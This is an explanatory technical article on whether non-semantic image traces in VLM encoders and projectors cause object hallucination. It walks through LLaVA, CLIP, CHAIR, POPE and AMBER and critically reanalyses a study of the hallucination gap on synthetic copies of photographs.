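# Non-semantic shortcuts in the image encoders and projectors of vision-language models

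## How an image becomes tokens, and what a non-semantic shortcut is

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes in images and text and answers in text. Papers also call it an LVLM or an MLLM. Most VLMs have three parts: an image encoder, which turns the picture into vectors of numbers; a projector, which converts those vectors into a form the language model can process; and the language model, which writes the answer. VLMs are known to sometimes report objects that are not in the picture. Most attempts to reduce these errors work on the language model. Some researchers have studied the earlier parts instead, because the image encoder's output can carry information besides what the picture shows, such as traces of file compression, of the camera, or of the program that generated the image. Whether such traces lead VLMs to report absent objects is an open question, and answering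 it requires attention to where in the model a trace sits and what each experiment measures.

### One image, step by step

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a VLM with a very simple design that many hallucination experiments test. Within months, the same group presented an improved version, LLaVA-1.5, in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). LLaVA-1.5 is the easiest version to explain using actual sizes.

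The software first resizes the picture to 336 × 336 pixels. The image encoder, a Vision Transformer, cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. Each patch starts out as 588 raw colour values. The encoder's layers then mix information between patches, so that the final vector for a patch of sky also depends on what is in the rest of the frame. Out come 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The projector turns every one of them into a vector of 5,120 numbers, the width of a word embedding in the larger LLaVA-1.5 model, as *X-LLaVA* (2024) lists. In the notation of the original LLaVA, with $X_v$ for the image and $g$ for the encoder,

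$$Z_v = g(X_v), \qquad H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

where $W$ is the projector, at first a single matrix. The vectors $H_v$ go into the input sequence next to the embedded words of the question. From there on the language model treats them like any other part of its input and computes the answer one token at a time, each conditioned on the image, the question and the answer so far.

People call both $Z_v$, the vectors before the projector, and $H_v$, the vectors after it, "image tokens". This causes confusion because the same experiment can give different results on the two. The language model receives only 576 vectors, not the pixels, and nothing in those vectors marks which part of the numbers reflects a dog and which part reflects the JPEG settings.

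LLaVA's training has two stages. In the first, Liu and colleagues trained only the projector, on 595,000 image–caption pairs. In the second, they trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. They kept the encoder frozen throughout. This training can therefore teach the rest of the model to ignore or rely on something in the encoder's output, but it cannot change what the encoder extracts, which depends on the encoder's own earlier training.

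### How CLIP learned to see

LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP at OpenAI by training an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. The training task is matching. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, compute one vector $I_i$ for each image and one vector $T_j$ for each text, and compare every image with every text:

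$$s_{ij} = \frac{\cos(I_i, T_j)}{\tau}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The left-hand term inside the brackets is small when image $i$ is more similar to its own text than to the other texts in the batch. The right-hand term is small when text $i$ is more similar to its own image than to the other images. The temperature $\tau$, which training also adjusts, controls how sharply the loss penalizes wrong pairs that are almost as similar as the right one. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so 32,768 of the about 1.07 billion possible pairings in each batch are right.

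This loss rewards the use of anything in the image that helps pick out the right text. That will mostly be the content, but if pictures of one subject tend to share a camera setting, a pixel-level trace of that setting also helps a little, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two. CLIP's only data augmentation (random alteration of the training images) was a random square crop. Cropping changes which part of the scene is in view but leaves colour, sharpness and noise alone, so it didn't train the encoder to discard them.

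CLIP's training loss applies to one summary vector per image, whereas LLaVA uses the grid of patch vectors from near the end of the network. CLIP's training shaped those patch vectors only indirectly, through their contribution to the summary vector.

### Three kinds of projector

The original LLaVA used a linear layer, which applies one matrix to each patch vector separately. LLaVA-1.5 replaced it with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) made of two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them. In the step-by-step comparison by Liu and colleagues, that change alone brought modest gains, from 1323.8 to 1355.2 on MME, a general perception benchmark, and from 26.3 to 27.8 on MM-Vet, which tests open conversation about images. Both designs keep one token per patch, so 576 patch vectors become 576 tokens.

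*BLIP-2* (2023) introduced the Q-Former to link a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model. It is a small transformer with a fixed set of learned vectors, called queries, which are the same for every image. In every other block, each query attends to the encoder's features by taking a weighted average over the patches, with weights that depend on the image. The output is 32 vectors of 768 numbers whatever the image's resolution, so it can keep only some of the encoder's information. Training pushes the queries toward visual information that is relevant to the accompanying text, and the language model does not receive anything the queries miss.

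Such a bottleneck might filter out traces unrelated to the image's content, or it might concentrate them if they correlate with the text. The architecture alone does not determine which happens.

### What current models use

Most of the hallucination experiments on encoders and projectors used models from 2023, such as LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and the first Qwen-VL. Open models have changed somewhat since then. Most no longer use the Q-Former, and *LLaVA Steering* (2024) attributes its decline to inefficient training and a loss of visual meaning. Most now use an MLP, usually with a step that merges neighbouring patches to reduce the number of tokens.

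Alibaba's Qwen3-VL is typical. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its encoder starts from SigLIP 2, Google's successor to CLIP, and is trained further on images of varying size. A two-layer MLP compresses each 2 × 2 block of features into one token. Meta's model in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) uses a frozen encoder, the Perception Encoder, as LLaVA did with its own. It turns a 448 × 448 image into 1,024 patches and then 256 tokens, and it uses at most 4,096 tokens for large images. DeepSeek trained its own encoder from scratch for the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and merges 3 × 3 blocks before the MLP. Nvidia also uses an in-house encoder, C-RADIOv4-H, in its open Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, according to The Decoder's *With Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, Nvidia reveals what really goes into a modern multimodal model* (2026).

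Training on text still matters for these encoders. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compared a language-aligned Perception Encoder with DINOv3, an encoder that learns from images without captions, and found that DINOv3 converged slowly inside a VLM. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), variants of SigLIP 2 took the top nine places. CLIP's descendants therefore remain the default, and so does their caption-matching objective, which could in principle reward non-semantic traces.

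Qwen3-VL uses DeepStack, a technique that feeds features from several encoder layers into several layers of the language model. This makes older findings harder to apply, because editing the image tokens at the input leaves the injected features unchanged. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares three independent versions of DeepStack, which differ in whether the later injections add resolution or only features from another encoder depth. The STEP3 team tried DeepStack but left it out after scores rose on some benchmarks and fell on others.

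The other development is to drop the encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) describes Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified, which projects merged blocks of raw pixels, 48 × 48 per token, straight into the language model. Dropping the encoder still lowers accuracy at small scale. With a 1.7-billion-parameter language model and equal compute, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports an average of 39.0% on visual question answering without an encoder and 44.4% with an encoder trained from scratch. Because such a model has no encoder, any sensitivity to compression or camera would have to arise in the language model's own layers.

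### Non-semantic cues and shortcuts

A non-semantic cue is a statistical property of an image that does not depend on what the image depicts. For example, two copies of a dog photograph saved at different JPEG qualities show the same dog, but their pixels differ systematically. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies a large class of these cues, which it calls metadata traces. They are marks left in the pixels by processing (compression, sharpening, resizing) and by taking the picture (camera model, exposure time, aperture, focal length). The name is slightly misleading, because the marks remain after someone deletes the written metadata from the file. An image generator's fingerprint is also a non-semantic cue. Most such cues are hard to see, but some are visible, such as the blocks produced by crude compression.

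A shortcut is a cue that a model relies on because it correlated with the right answer in training, even though the task is not about that cue. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on the model and its training set. For instance, Stojnić and colleagues found that among captioned web images, pictures about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. If an encoder uses the pixel trace of a long lens to decide that a picture shows football, that trace has become a shortcut, and it can mislead the encoder when a garden is photographed with a telephoto lens.

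In *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced the phrase "non-semantic shortcuts" to the study of hallucination. They suggested that such shortcuts might explain why VLMs make more errors on generated copies of photographs than on the originals. They inferred the shortcuts from the models' behaviour and did not identify a particular cue.

Other causes can produce the same symptom. One is a visible context cue, such as a bird feeder that leads a model to report a bird. The feeder is part of what the picture shows, and a person might make the same guess. Another is a language prior, which is a language model's learned tendency to predict certain words after others. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) give the example of a captioning model that described a plate of broccoli as broccoli "and a fork". They had trained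 a classifier to predict objects from the image alone and a language model to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. The classifier predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork".

In principle, one can separate these causes by changing the image and checking what happens to the error. An error that comes from a language prior should survive when the image is replaced with a blank one. Painting out the feeder should remove an error that comes from context. Re-encoding the file, which leaves every object in place, should change an error that comes from compression. Real errors often have several causes at once, so a finding of the form "more hallucination on images of type X" does not show which causes are responsible.

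### Encoded, used, causal

An experiment on non-semantic shortcuts in VLMs can support the claim that the image tokens *encode* a cue, that the model *uses* it, or that it *causes hallucination*. Much of the disagreement about these shortcuts comes from not separating these three claims.

The standard test for encoding is a linear probe. The experimenter freezes the encoder, computes feature vectors for many images, and trains a linear classifier on those vectors to predict, say, the JPEG quality. If all the strongly compressed images showed cats, the probe could succeed by detecting cats. Stojnić and colleagues avoid this problem for processing traces by randomly assigning the processing settings to images, so that an image's content doesn't predict its setting. Accuracy well above chance then means that a single linear layer can extract the information from the features, but not that anything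 downstream does. Much of the information in a VLM's tokens never affects an answer. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may be encoded nonlinearly.

To show that a model uses a cue, one has to change the cue, hold the content fixed, and see whether the output changes. Stojnić and colleagues do this for encoders, using a classifier that labels each image by its nearest neighbours in feature space. They reprocess the reference images so that the compression cue favours either the correct class or other classes, then compare the accuracies. A difference shows that compression traces interfere with recognition. Their test contains no language model, though, so it doesn't directly measure the effect on a VLM's answers. The natural equivalent for a full VLM is to ask the same question about differently compressed versions of one photograph. However, heavy compression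 removes detail as well as leaving a trace, so a model that stops reporting a distant bicycle may no longer have enough detail to recognise it.

Testing whether a cue causes hallucination requires altering the part of the image tokens that carries the cue and counting the invented objects before and after. *SHIELD* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this general technique. It feeds random noise through the encoder, averages the resulting tokens, subtracts that average from the tokens of a real image, and then measures hallucination in the answers. A drop after such an edit is good evidence that something in the tokens contributed to the errors, but weaker evidence of what it was. To show that a compression trace was responsible, an experimenter would have to remove specifically the direction in which a probe finds compression, and show that removing another direction of the same size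 reduces hallucination less. The measure used must also count only invented objects, and the common measures differ in whether they do.

### Counting objects that are not there

Here, an object hallucination is a statement by the model that an object is in the image when it is not. Failing to mention an object that is there is a different error. Rohrbach and colleagues made the same distinction, reasoning that a caption is a summary and isn't expected to list everything.

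Their measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), works on free descriptions. A program extracts the objects that a caption mentions, maps synonyms onto the 80 object categories of COCO, a standard set of annotated photographs, and checks them against the human annotations. Two scores follow:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

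Their own example is a photograph of a woman on the phone. One captioning model says she is sitting on a bench, but there is no bench. Its caption mentions three objects, woman, phone and bench, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/3 and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1. Another model mentions only the woman and the phone and scores 0 on both. Across the two captions, $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1/2, but $\text{CHAIR}_i$ depends on the averaging. Pooling all mentions gives 1/5, or 0.20, while averaging the two captions' scores gives about 0.17. The original CHAIR pools mentions and the newer benchmark AMBER averages per response, as *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, so scores from the two are not interchangeable.

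CHAIR scores also depend strongly on output length and prompt wording. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images. The average output grew from 64 to 91 words, and $\text{CHAIR}_i$ rose from 10.5% to 18.8%.

Li and colleagues therefore proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces the caption with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". They took 500 COCO images and wrote six questions for each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. They picked the absent objects in one of three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset (popular), or from objects that often appear together with those in the image (adversarial). The two harder settings, popular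 and adversarial, use a pattern Li and colleagues had found in captions, where roughly half of the invented objects belonged to the ten most common COCO categories.

POPE treats "yes" as the positive answer. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, recall is the share of present objects that get a "yes", F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and the yes-rate is the share of all questions that the model answers with "yes". Here is how three imaginary models would score on the six questions for one image:

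| Model | Present objects | Absent objects | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 yes | 1 yes, 2 no | 83.3 | 75.0 | 100 | 85.7 | 66.7 |
| B | 2 yes, 1 no | 3 no | 83.3 | 100 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 33.3 |
| C | 3 yes | 3 yes | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100 | 66.7 | 100 |

Models A and B have the same accuracy. A has invented an object. B has invented nothing and overlooked something, and B's F1 is nevertheless the lower of the two. A fall in POPE accuracy or F1 is thus no proof of more hallucination, because a wrong "no" lowers both. The yes-rate resolves the ambiguity. Since half the questions have the answer "yes", accuracy $a$ and yes-rate $y$, both as fractions, are enough to recover each kind of error as a share of all questions:

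$$\text{wrong yes} = \frac{(1-a)+(y-\tfrac{1}{2})}{2}, \qquad \text{wrong no} = \frac{(1-a)-(y-\tfrac{1}{2})}{2}$$

InstructBLIP, for example, reached 74.37% accuracy on the adversarial questions with a yes-rate of 68.97%. By this formula, it wrongly answered "yes" to 22.3% of the questions and wrongly answered "no" to 3.3%, so most of its errors were claims that an absent object was in the image.

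Multimodal-GPT behaved like Model C, answering "yes" to every popular and adversarial question and so earning an F1 of 66.67. This weakens one of Li and colleagues' arguments for POPE, that LLaVA's F1 hardly changed across four wordings of the question (66.67 to 68.65). LLaVA answered "yes" more than 95% of the time with the standard wording, and a model that nearly always answers "yes" will have an F1 near 66.67 under any wording. POPE scores also depend on parts of the VLM other than the encoder. In *A Strong Baseline*, the same SigLIP 2 encoder scored 84.65 on POPE with one language model and 91.82 with another.

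Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, combined both approaches on 1,004 newly annotated images, with labels that include background objects such as the floor. For free descriptions they report CHAIR together with Cover, the share of annotated objects that the description mentions, and Hal, the share of descriptions with at least one invented object. They also report Cog, which counts invented objects that appear on a list of things annotators thought the scene would suggest. A model can lower its CHAIR score by saying less, so *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) reports every hallucination score next to a coverage score. Hal penalises thoroughness. GPT-4V mentioned more of the annotated objects than Qwen-VL (67.1% against 49.4%) and had a lower CHAIR (4.6 against 5.5), but its Hal was higher (30.7 against 23.6).

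AMBER treats "no" as the positive answer when computing precision and recall on its yes-or-no questions, whereas POPE treats "yes" as positive. The overall AMBER Score is the average of 1 − CHAIR and the F1 from these questions. AMBER's object-existence questions cover only absent objects, so every error is an invented object. This makes them a cleaner test of hallucination than POPE accuracy, although a model that answers "no" to everything would get a perfect score on them.

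## Synthetic copies of photographs and the hallucination gap

The suspicion that VLMs pick up non-semantic shortcuts from generated images goes back to one experiment. Gao and colleagues at Beijing Jiaotong University made a synthetic copy of each photograph in POPE and AMBER, then asked the same models the same questions about both versions. If a copy shows exactly what its photograph shows, any difference in the answers must come from something other than content. The models usually did worse on the copies, and the researchers named the difference "synthetic image-induced hallucination bias". The synthetic gap, a shorter name for it, is the difference in a hallucination score between natural images and synthetic images meant to show the same content. Whether the gap is evidence of shortcuts depends on which errors make it up and how closely the copies match the photographs.

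### From photograph to copy

Stable Diffusion 1.5, the image generator in this experiment, takes only a text prompt, so each photograph first had to be described in a caption. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote the initial captions. These named some objects that were not in the photograph, left out some that were, and often exceeded 77 tokens, the most that Stable Diffusion 1.5 reads before dropping the rest. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each caption using the benchmark's human annotations, correcting which objects appear, how many there are and how they relate to one another. After this step, the key objects generally fell within the token limit.

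Image generators often leave out part of what the prompt describes, so Gao and colleagues produced several candidates per caption from different random seeds. They ran an automatic segmentation tool, which outlines and names the objects in a picture, and discarded candidates with more or fewer objects than the photograph. From the rest, they kept copies with a low DreamSim distance from the photograph (a measure designed to agree with human judgements of similarity) and a high CLIP score against the written annotations (the cosine similarity of CLIP's image and text vectors). LLaVA's image encoder is also a CLIP model, so the CLIP filter favours copies in which a closely related encoder already detects the annotated content. If anything, this should make LLaVA's hallucination gap smaller.

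The models were MiniGPT-4, mPLUG-Owl, the first LLaVA, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, all from 2023. Answers about a synthetic copy were scored against the annotations of the original photograph.

### More invented objects, or fewer correct ones?

On AMBER, each model described every image and answered questions about objects absent from it. The table gives CHAIR (lower is better) and Cover (higher is better) for the descriptions. The last column gives the share of absent objects for which the model correctly answered "no". Each cell shows the score on photographs, then on copies, in per cent.

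| Model | CHAIR | Cover | Correct "no" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 22.0 → 23.7 | 59.5 → 52.4 | 10.7 → 10.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 14.8 → 17.2 | 59.8 → 49.2 | 82.8 → 60.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 22.1 → 22.2 | 49.9 → 45.3 | 17.0 → 17.2 |
| LLaVA | 11.7 → 14.2 | 49.9 → 47.0 | 16.2 → 5.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.2 → 12.1 | 50.8 → 43.6 | 72.8 → 70.9 |
| Qwen-VL | 6.8 → 10.0 | 49.3 → 33.8 | 82.5 → 87.4 |

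CHAIR rose for every model, most of all for LLaVA-1.5, where it rose by 4.9. Some of the smaller rises, such as mPLUG-Owl's 0.1, could be noise. Wang and colleagues had tested several of these models on the same photographs and got a CHAIR of 7.8 for LLaVA-1.5, 5.5 for Qwen-VL and 21.6 for mPLUG-Owl, so two measurements of one model can differ by about a point, which is much less than LLaVA-1.5's rise.

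CHAIR is a fraction, however, and it also goes up when a model mentions fewer correct objects. Cover fell for every model. Combining the two scores gives a rough estimate of how many invented objects a model mentions for each annotated object in the image:

$$\text{invented} \approx \text{Cover} \times \frac{\text{CHAIR}}{1-\text{CHAIR}}$$

For LLaVA-1.5, this estimate rises from 0.039 on photographs to 0.060 on copies, an increase of about half. If it had stayed at 0.039, the lower Cover alone would have raised CHAIR only to 8.3, so LLaVA-1.5 does mention more unlisted objects. For Qwen-VL, the estimate barely changes, from 0.036 to 0.038, so nearly all of its rise in CHAIR comes from naming fewer of the listed objects. The first LLaVA shows a modest increase, while mPLUG-Owl and both sizes of MiniGPT-4 show none. The estimate is rough because AMBER averages its scores over responses. It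 shouldn't be relied on heavily for MiniGPT-4 13B, because Gao and colleagues plot that model's number of hallucinated objects against response length and see more growth on the copies.

The wording of the request matters too. Besides "Describe this image", Gao and colleagues asked four of the models for a brief and for a detailed caption. CHAIR was higher on copies every time:

| Model | Brief caption | Detailed caption |
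|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 5.3 → 7.7 | 13.5 → 16.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 9.7 → 12.5 | 20.6 → 21.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.8 → 6.7 | 6.2 → 10.3 |
| Qwen-VL | 6.1 → 12.8 | 6.3 → 14.8 |

With these prompts, Qwen-VL's estimated number of invented objects does go up, by 60 to 80%. LLaVA-1.5's goes up with all three prompts. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR was also higher on the copies at every temperature tested (temperature controls how random the choice of each next word is). So sampling settings and prompt wording can't explain LLaVA-1.5's gap.

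### On POPE, the gap consists of missed objects

On POPE's random split, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy falls from 90.00% on photographs to 84.37% on synthetic copies, and Qwen-VL's falls from 86.07% to 78.37%. The yes-rate shows that most of this drop comes from misses, where the model says a present object is absent, rather than from hallucinated objects.

LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 51.20% of the random-split questions about photographs and to 45.17% of those about copies. On the photographs, 10.00% of its answers were wrong and its yes-rate was 1.20 points above one half, so wrong "yes" answers made up (10.00 + 1.20)/2 = 5.6% of all questions and wrong "no" answers (10.00 − 1.20)/2 = 4.4%. On the copies, 15.63% were wrong and the yes-rate was 4.83 points below one half, which gives 5.4% and 10.2%. With 3,000 questions in each split, LLaVA-1.5 said an absent object was present about 168 times on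 the photographs and 162 times on the copies, while its misses of present objects rose from about 132 to 307.

The same arithmetic for the other splits, and for the other models whose figures are consistent, gives these shares of all questions, in per cent:

| Model and split | Absent object, "yes" | Present object, "no" |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 5.6 → 5.4 | 4.4 → 10.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, popular | 9.1 → 8.4 | 4.5 → 10.3 |
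| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 15.7 → 14.9 | 4.6 → 10.3 |
| Qwen-VL, random | 1.0 → 1.4 | 12.9 → 20.3 |
| Qwen-VL, popular | 2.7 → 3.3 | 12.4 → 19.9 |
| Qwen-VL, adversarial | 4.8 → 5.2 | 12.5 → 19.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl, random | 38.5 → 39.1 | 1.3 → 2.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl, adversarial | 45.3 → 45.5 | 1.2 → 1.6 |

The three splits use the same questions about present objects, so a model's misses are nearly the same in each. In all three splits, LLaVA-1.5 falsely reports slightly fewer objects on the synthetic copies than on the original photographs. Qwen-VL falsely reports slightly more, but misses account for over nine-tenths of its lost accuracy. Under the definition of object hallucination used here, POPE shows almost no synthetic gap for either model.

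A few of the printed figures cannot be right. Gao and colleagues list mPLUG-Owl's yes-rate on the popular split as 93.43% for photographs and 53.43% for copies, a drop of 40 points. On POPE, F1 follows from accuracy $a$ and yes-rate $y$:

$$F_1 = \frac{a + y - \tfrac{1}{2}}{y + \tfrac{1}{2}}$$

An accuracy of 52.43% and a yes-rate of 53.43% would give an F1 of 54.0, but the listed F1 is 67.41, which needs a yes-rate of about 96%. The 53.43 is probably a misprint for a number in the nineties, like mPLUG-Owl's yes-rate on the adversarial copies (93.93%). The F1 scores of MiniGPT-4 and the first LLaVA on copies are also one to three points too high for their accuracies and yes-rates, perhaps because some answers were neither "yes" nor "no". If MiniGPT-4's reported accuracy and yes-rate are correct, its false "yes" answers on the adversarial split were 25.8% for photographs and 28.4% for copies,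 making it the only model whose POPE results may include a real increase in invented objects.

Gao and colleagues noticed that the models answered "yes" less often on copies, and they attributed this to non-semantic shortcuts weakening the models' confidence. A general tendency to avoid "yes" should reduce "yes" answers about both present and absent objects. On the adversarial split, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 31.5% of the questions about absent objects in photographs, which left plenty of room for a drop, but the figure fell only to 29.9% on copies. Its wrong "no" answers about present objects rose from 9.1% to 20.7% of those questions. The change is therefore concentrated on objects that should be in the picture. Either the model has trouble recognising these objects in the copies, or some of them are missing from the copies.

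AMBER's 4,924 questions about absent objects test only whether a model invents objects, and the results vary by model. MiniGPT-4 13B loses 22.6 points on the synthetic copies, which amounts to about 1,100 more false "yes" answers. LLaVA-1.5 loses 1.9 points, mPLUG-Owl hardly changes, and Qwen-VL gains 4.9. Gao and colleagues discount the Qwen-VL result because the correct answer to all these questions is "no", which favors a model inclined to say "no". That explanation is fair, but it applies equally to the POPE comparison, where the same inclination counts against Qwen-VL and appears as a larger gap.

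MiniGPT-4's large drop is also hard to trust, because its scores on these questions vary so much between papers. On the original photographs, Wang and colleagues measured 66.7% for the 7B version, against the 10.7% in the table above. Tu, Hu and Sang (2024) report 96.9% for MiniGPT-4 in *ODE*, a method for generating new hallucination tests. The first LLaVA's drop from 16.2% to 5.5% is hard to trust for the same reason. Wang and colleagues measured 4.4% for a LLaVA on the original photographs, which differs from 16.2% by about as much as the drop. Different model versions and different ways of reading the answers may explain these discrepancies. LLaVA-1.5's scores vary far less, at 71.0%, 71.5% and 72.8% in the three papers.

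### Where in the description the errors fall

The second half of the claimed bias concerns where hallucinated objects appear in a description. Gao and colleagues measured each one's position as a fraction of the description's length and plotted smoothed distributions. The curve peaked near the beginning for photographs but was fairly flat for synthetic copies, with more of the hallucinated objects in the later parts. They concluded that a model tends toward safe content as it finishes describing a photograph, whereas a synthetic image continues to interfere with the model's output until the end.

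The baseline for this comparison is in doubt. On the same AMBER photographs, Wang and colleagues found hallucinated objects mostly in the middle and later parts of the descriptions, and suggested that early errors lead to further ones. If errors also come late on ordinary photographs, their lateness is not specific to synthetic images. The two papers share two authors, but Gao and colleagues do not discuss the conflict, which may arise because the papers used different sets of models.

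Late errors in a caption also have a rival cause, the language prior. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) compares a model's probabilities for each next word with and without the image. The two are very similar through most of a caption, except at the beginning and at the first words of some later sentences. This suggests that the text already written increasingly determines what comes next, and that many of the objects mentioned late come from the language prior. A poor start on a synthetic image could then lead to later errors without any visual cue acting at that point.

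To support their reading, Gao and colleagues observe that long answers widen the gap, but their own scores are mixed. From brief to detailed captions, the difference in CHAIR between copies and photographs grows for MiniGPT-4 (2.4 to 3.4 points) and Qwen-VL (6.7 to 8.5), stays about the same for LLaVA-1.5 (3.9 to 4.1) and nearly disappears for mPLUG-Owl (2.8 to 0.4). The ratio between the two scores is larger for brief captions in three of the four models. For LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR on copies is 2.4 times that on photographs for brief captions and 1.7 times for detailed ones.

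### Whose objects are on the list?

The extra errors are evidence of non-semantic shortcuts only if the copies match the photographs in content. Gao and colleagues do not describe annotating the copies separately, so the answer key is still the one made for the photographs.

A photograph of a kitchen might be annotated with a bowl, a spoon and a cat, while its synthetic copy shows the bowl and the cat, omits the spoon and adds a plant. A model that describes the copy perfectly mentions a bowl, a cat and a plant. Scored against the photograph's annotations, this description gets a CHAIR of 1/3 and a Cover of 2/3, where a perfect description of the photograph would get 0 and 1. If asked whether the copy contains a spoon, the model correctly answers "no", but POPE counts the answer as a miss. Omissions by the generator therefore lower Cover and increase the number of "no" answers that POPE counts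 as wrong, and additions raise CHAIR. The tables above show these changes for LLaVA-1.5.

LLaVA-1.5 missed 132 of the 1,500 labelled objects in the photographs and 307 in the copies. Omissions from the copies could explain the whole gap if about one labelled object in eight were missing, assuming the model answered "no" for every missing object and recognised the rest as well as it did in the photographs. The filters should have caught most such omissions, but they are automatic, and a segmentation tool can easily overlook or mislabel a small object.

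Even careful human labels have errors on this scale. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 POPE photographs. Of the questions with the answer "yes", 9.3% had a wrong label and another 13.8% were debatable, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those with the answer "no". Typical mistakes were a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and parsley labelled as broccoli. These errors do not necessarily carry over to the copies, because a caption corrected to say "motorcycle" may well produce a real motorcycle, which fits the label better than the scooter in the photograph.

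The results on attribute questions also suggest that the copies don't match the photographs in every detail. Gao and colleagues found that questions about an object's state, number or action contributed most of the extra errors on AMBER's yes-or-no part. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on these questions fell from 73.2% to 67.8%, and Qwen-VL's from 81.8% to 70.1%. GPT-3.5's revision of the captions covered existence, quantity and relations, but apparently not states and actions, and 77 tokens leave little space for them. If a dog is lying down in the photograph but standing in the copy, a model that answers correctly about the dog's posture in the copy will be marked wrong.

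Objects added by the generators are a harder explanation to support for the rise in LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR, because the yes-or-no results show little sign of them. Generators learn which things usually occur together, so they might add the plausible extras that AMBER's annotators listed as likely hallucinations. Yet Qwen-VL answered "no" to 87.4% of the questions about such objects in the copies, a higher share than in the photographs. Either the additions are few or Qwen-VL overlooks them. However, the questions cover only the listed objects, while CHAIR counts all 337 kinds of object that AMBER annotates, so a generator could still raise CHAIR by adding ordinary background objects outside that list.

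*Generative Ghost* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a later study of video search by a different group, includes a correction for imperfect matching that the POPE and AMBER scores lack. The researchers generated counterparts to 1,000 real test videos and stated that identical content is hard to achieve. The average CLIP similarity between originals and counterparts ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the method. To measure whether search models favour generated videos, they first ranked the real and generated videos separately and interleaved the two rankings. This gave the advantage that one set would have simply from fitting the search text better. They then subtracted that advantage from the one they observed when the search model ranked all the videos together.

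### Other differences between the two sets of images

Even if every object survived the copying, the photographs and copies could still differ in ways unrelated to a generator's fingerprint. COCO's photographs are JPEG files, usually 640 pixels on the longer side, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces 512 × 512 pixel images by default. Saving the copies without JPEG compression would make the comparison partly one between compressed and uncompressed files, a confound that also affects datasets for telling real images from generated ones. Gao and colleagues refer to an appendix for detailed settings, but their paper has no appendix, and its text does not mention file format, compression or image size.

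Image size alone probably doesn't explain the gap between photographs and their synthetic copies. When Wang and colleagues reduced AMBER's photographs to a quarter of their resolution, LLaVA-1.5's overall AMBER Score fell by 0.6 points, from 83.5 to 82.9, compared with a synthetic gap of 4.27 points on the same score. For Qwen-VL, the drop was also 0.6 points and the synthetic gap was 3.79. There is no such test for compression here.

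The synthetic copies also differ from the photographs in how well objects are drawn. A malformed bicycle can pass the filters if the segmentation tool recognises it, but a VLM may reasonably be less certain what it is. Gao and colleagues infer from the successful segmentation of the copies that their content is intact and that the confusion must arise elsewhere. However, they had selected the copies for successful segmentation, so it is weak evidence of anything further.

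Tu and colleagues, who work in the same laboratory, compared three sets of images with the same mix of objects: COCO photographs from POPE, recent photographs from the internet, and images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5. The models did best on the COCO photographs and about equally well on the other two sets. Tu and colleagues suspect that the models had been trained on the COCO photographs. The comparison is coarser because the images were not matched one to one. It did remove one problem, since they discarded generated images in which a detector could not find the requested objects. Part of the gap on POPE may therefore come from the models' familiarity with the COCO photographs rather than from whether an image is real or generated.

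Memorisation works less well as an explanation for AMBER, because Wang and colleagues chose its photographs from COCO's unannotated test set and from Unsplash, a site of free photographs, to avoid training data. LLaVA-1.5's higher CHAIR on the copies therefore needs another explanation. The copies may still look less like the training data overall, and Gao and colleagues describe the situation as models trained on natural data being applied to synthetic data. A model can become less accurate on unfamiliar input without relying on any shortcut.

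### Newer models and generators

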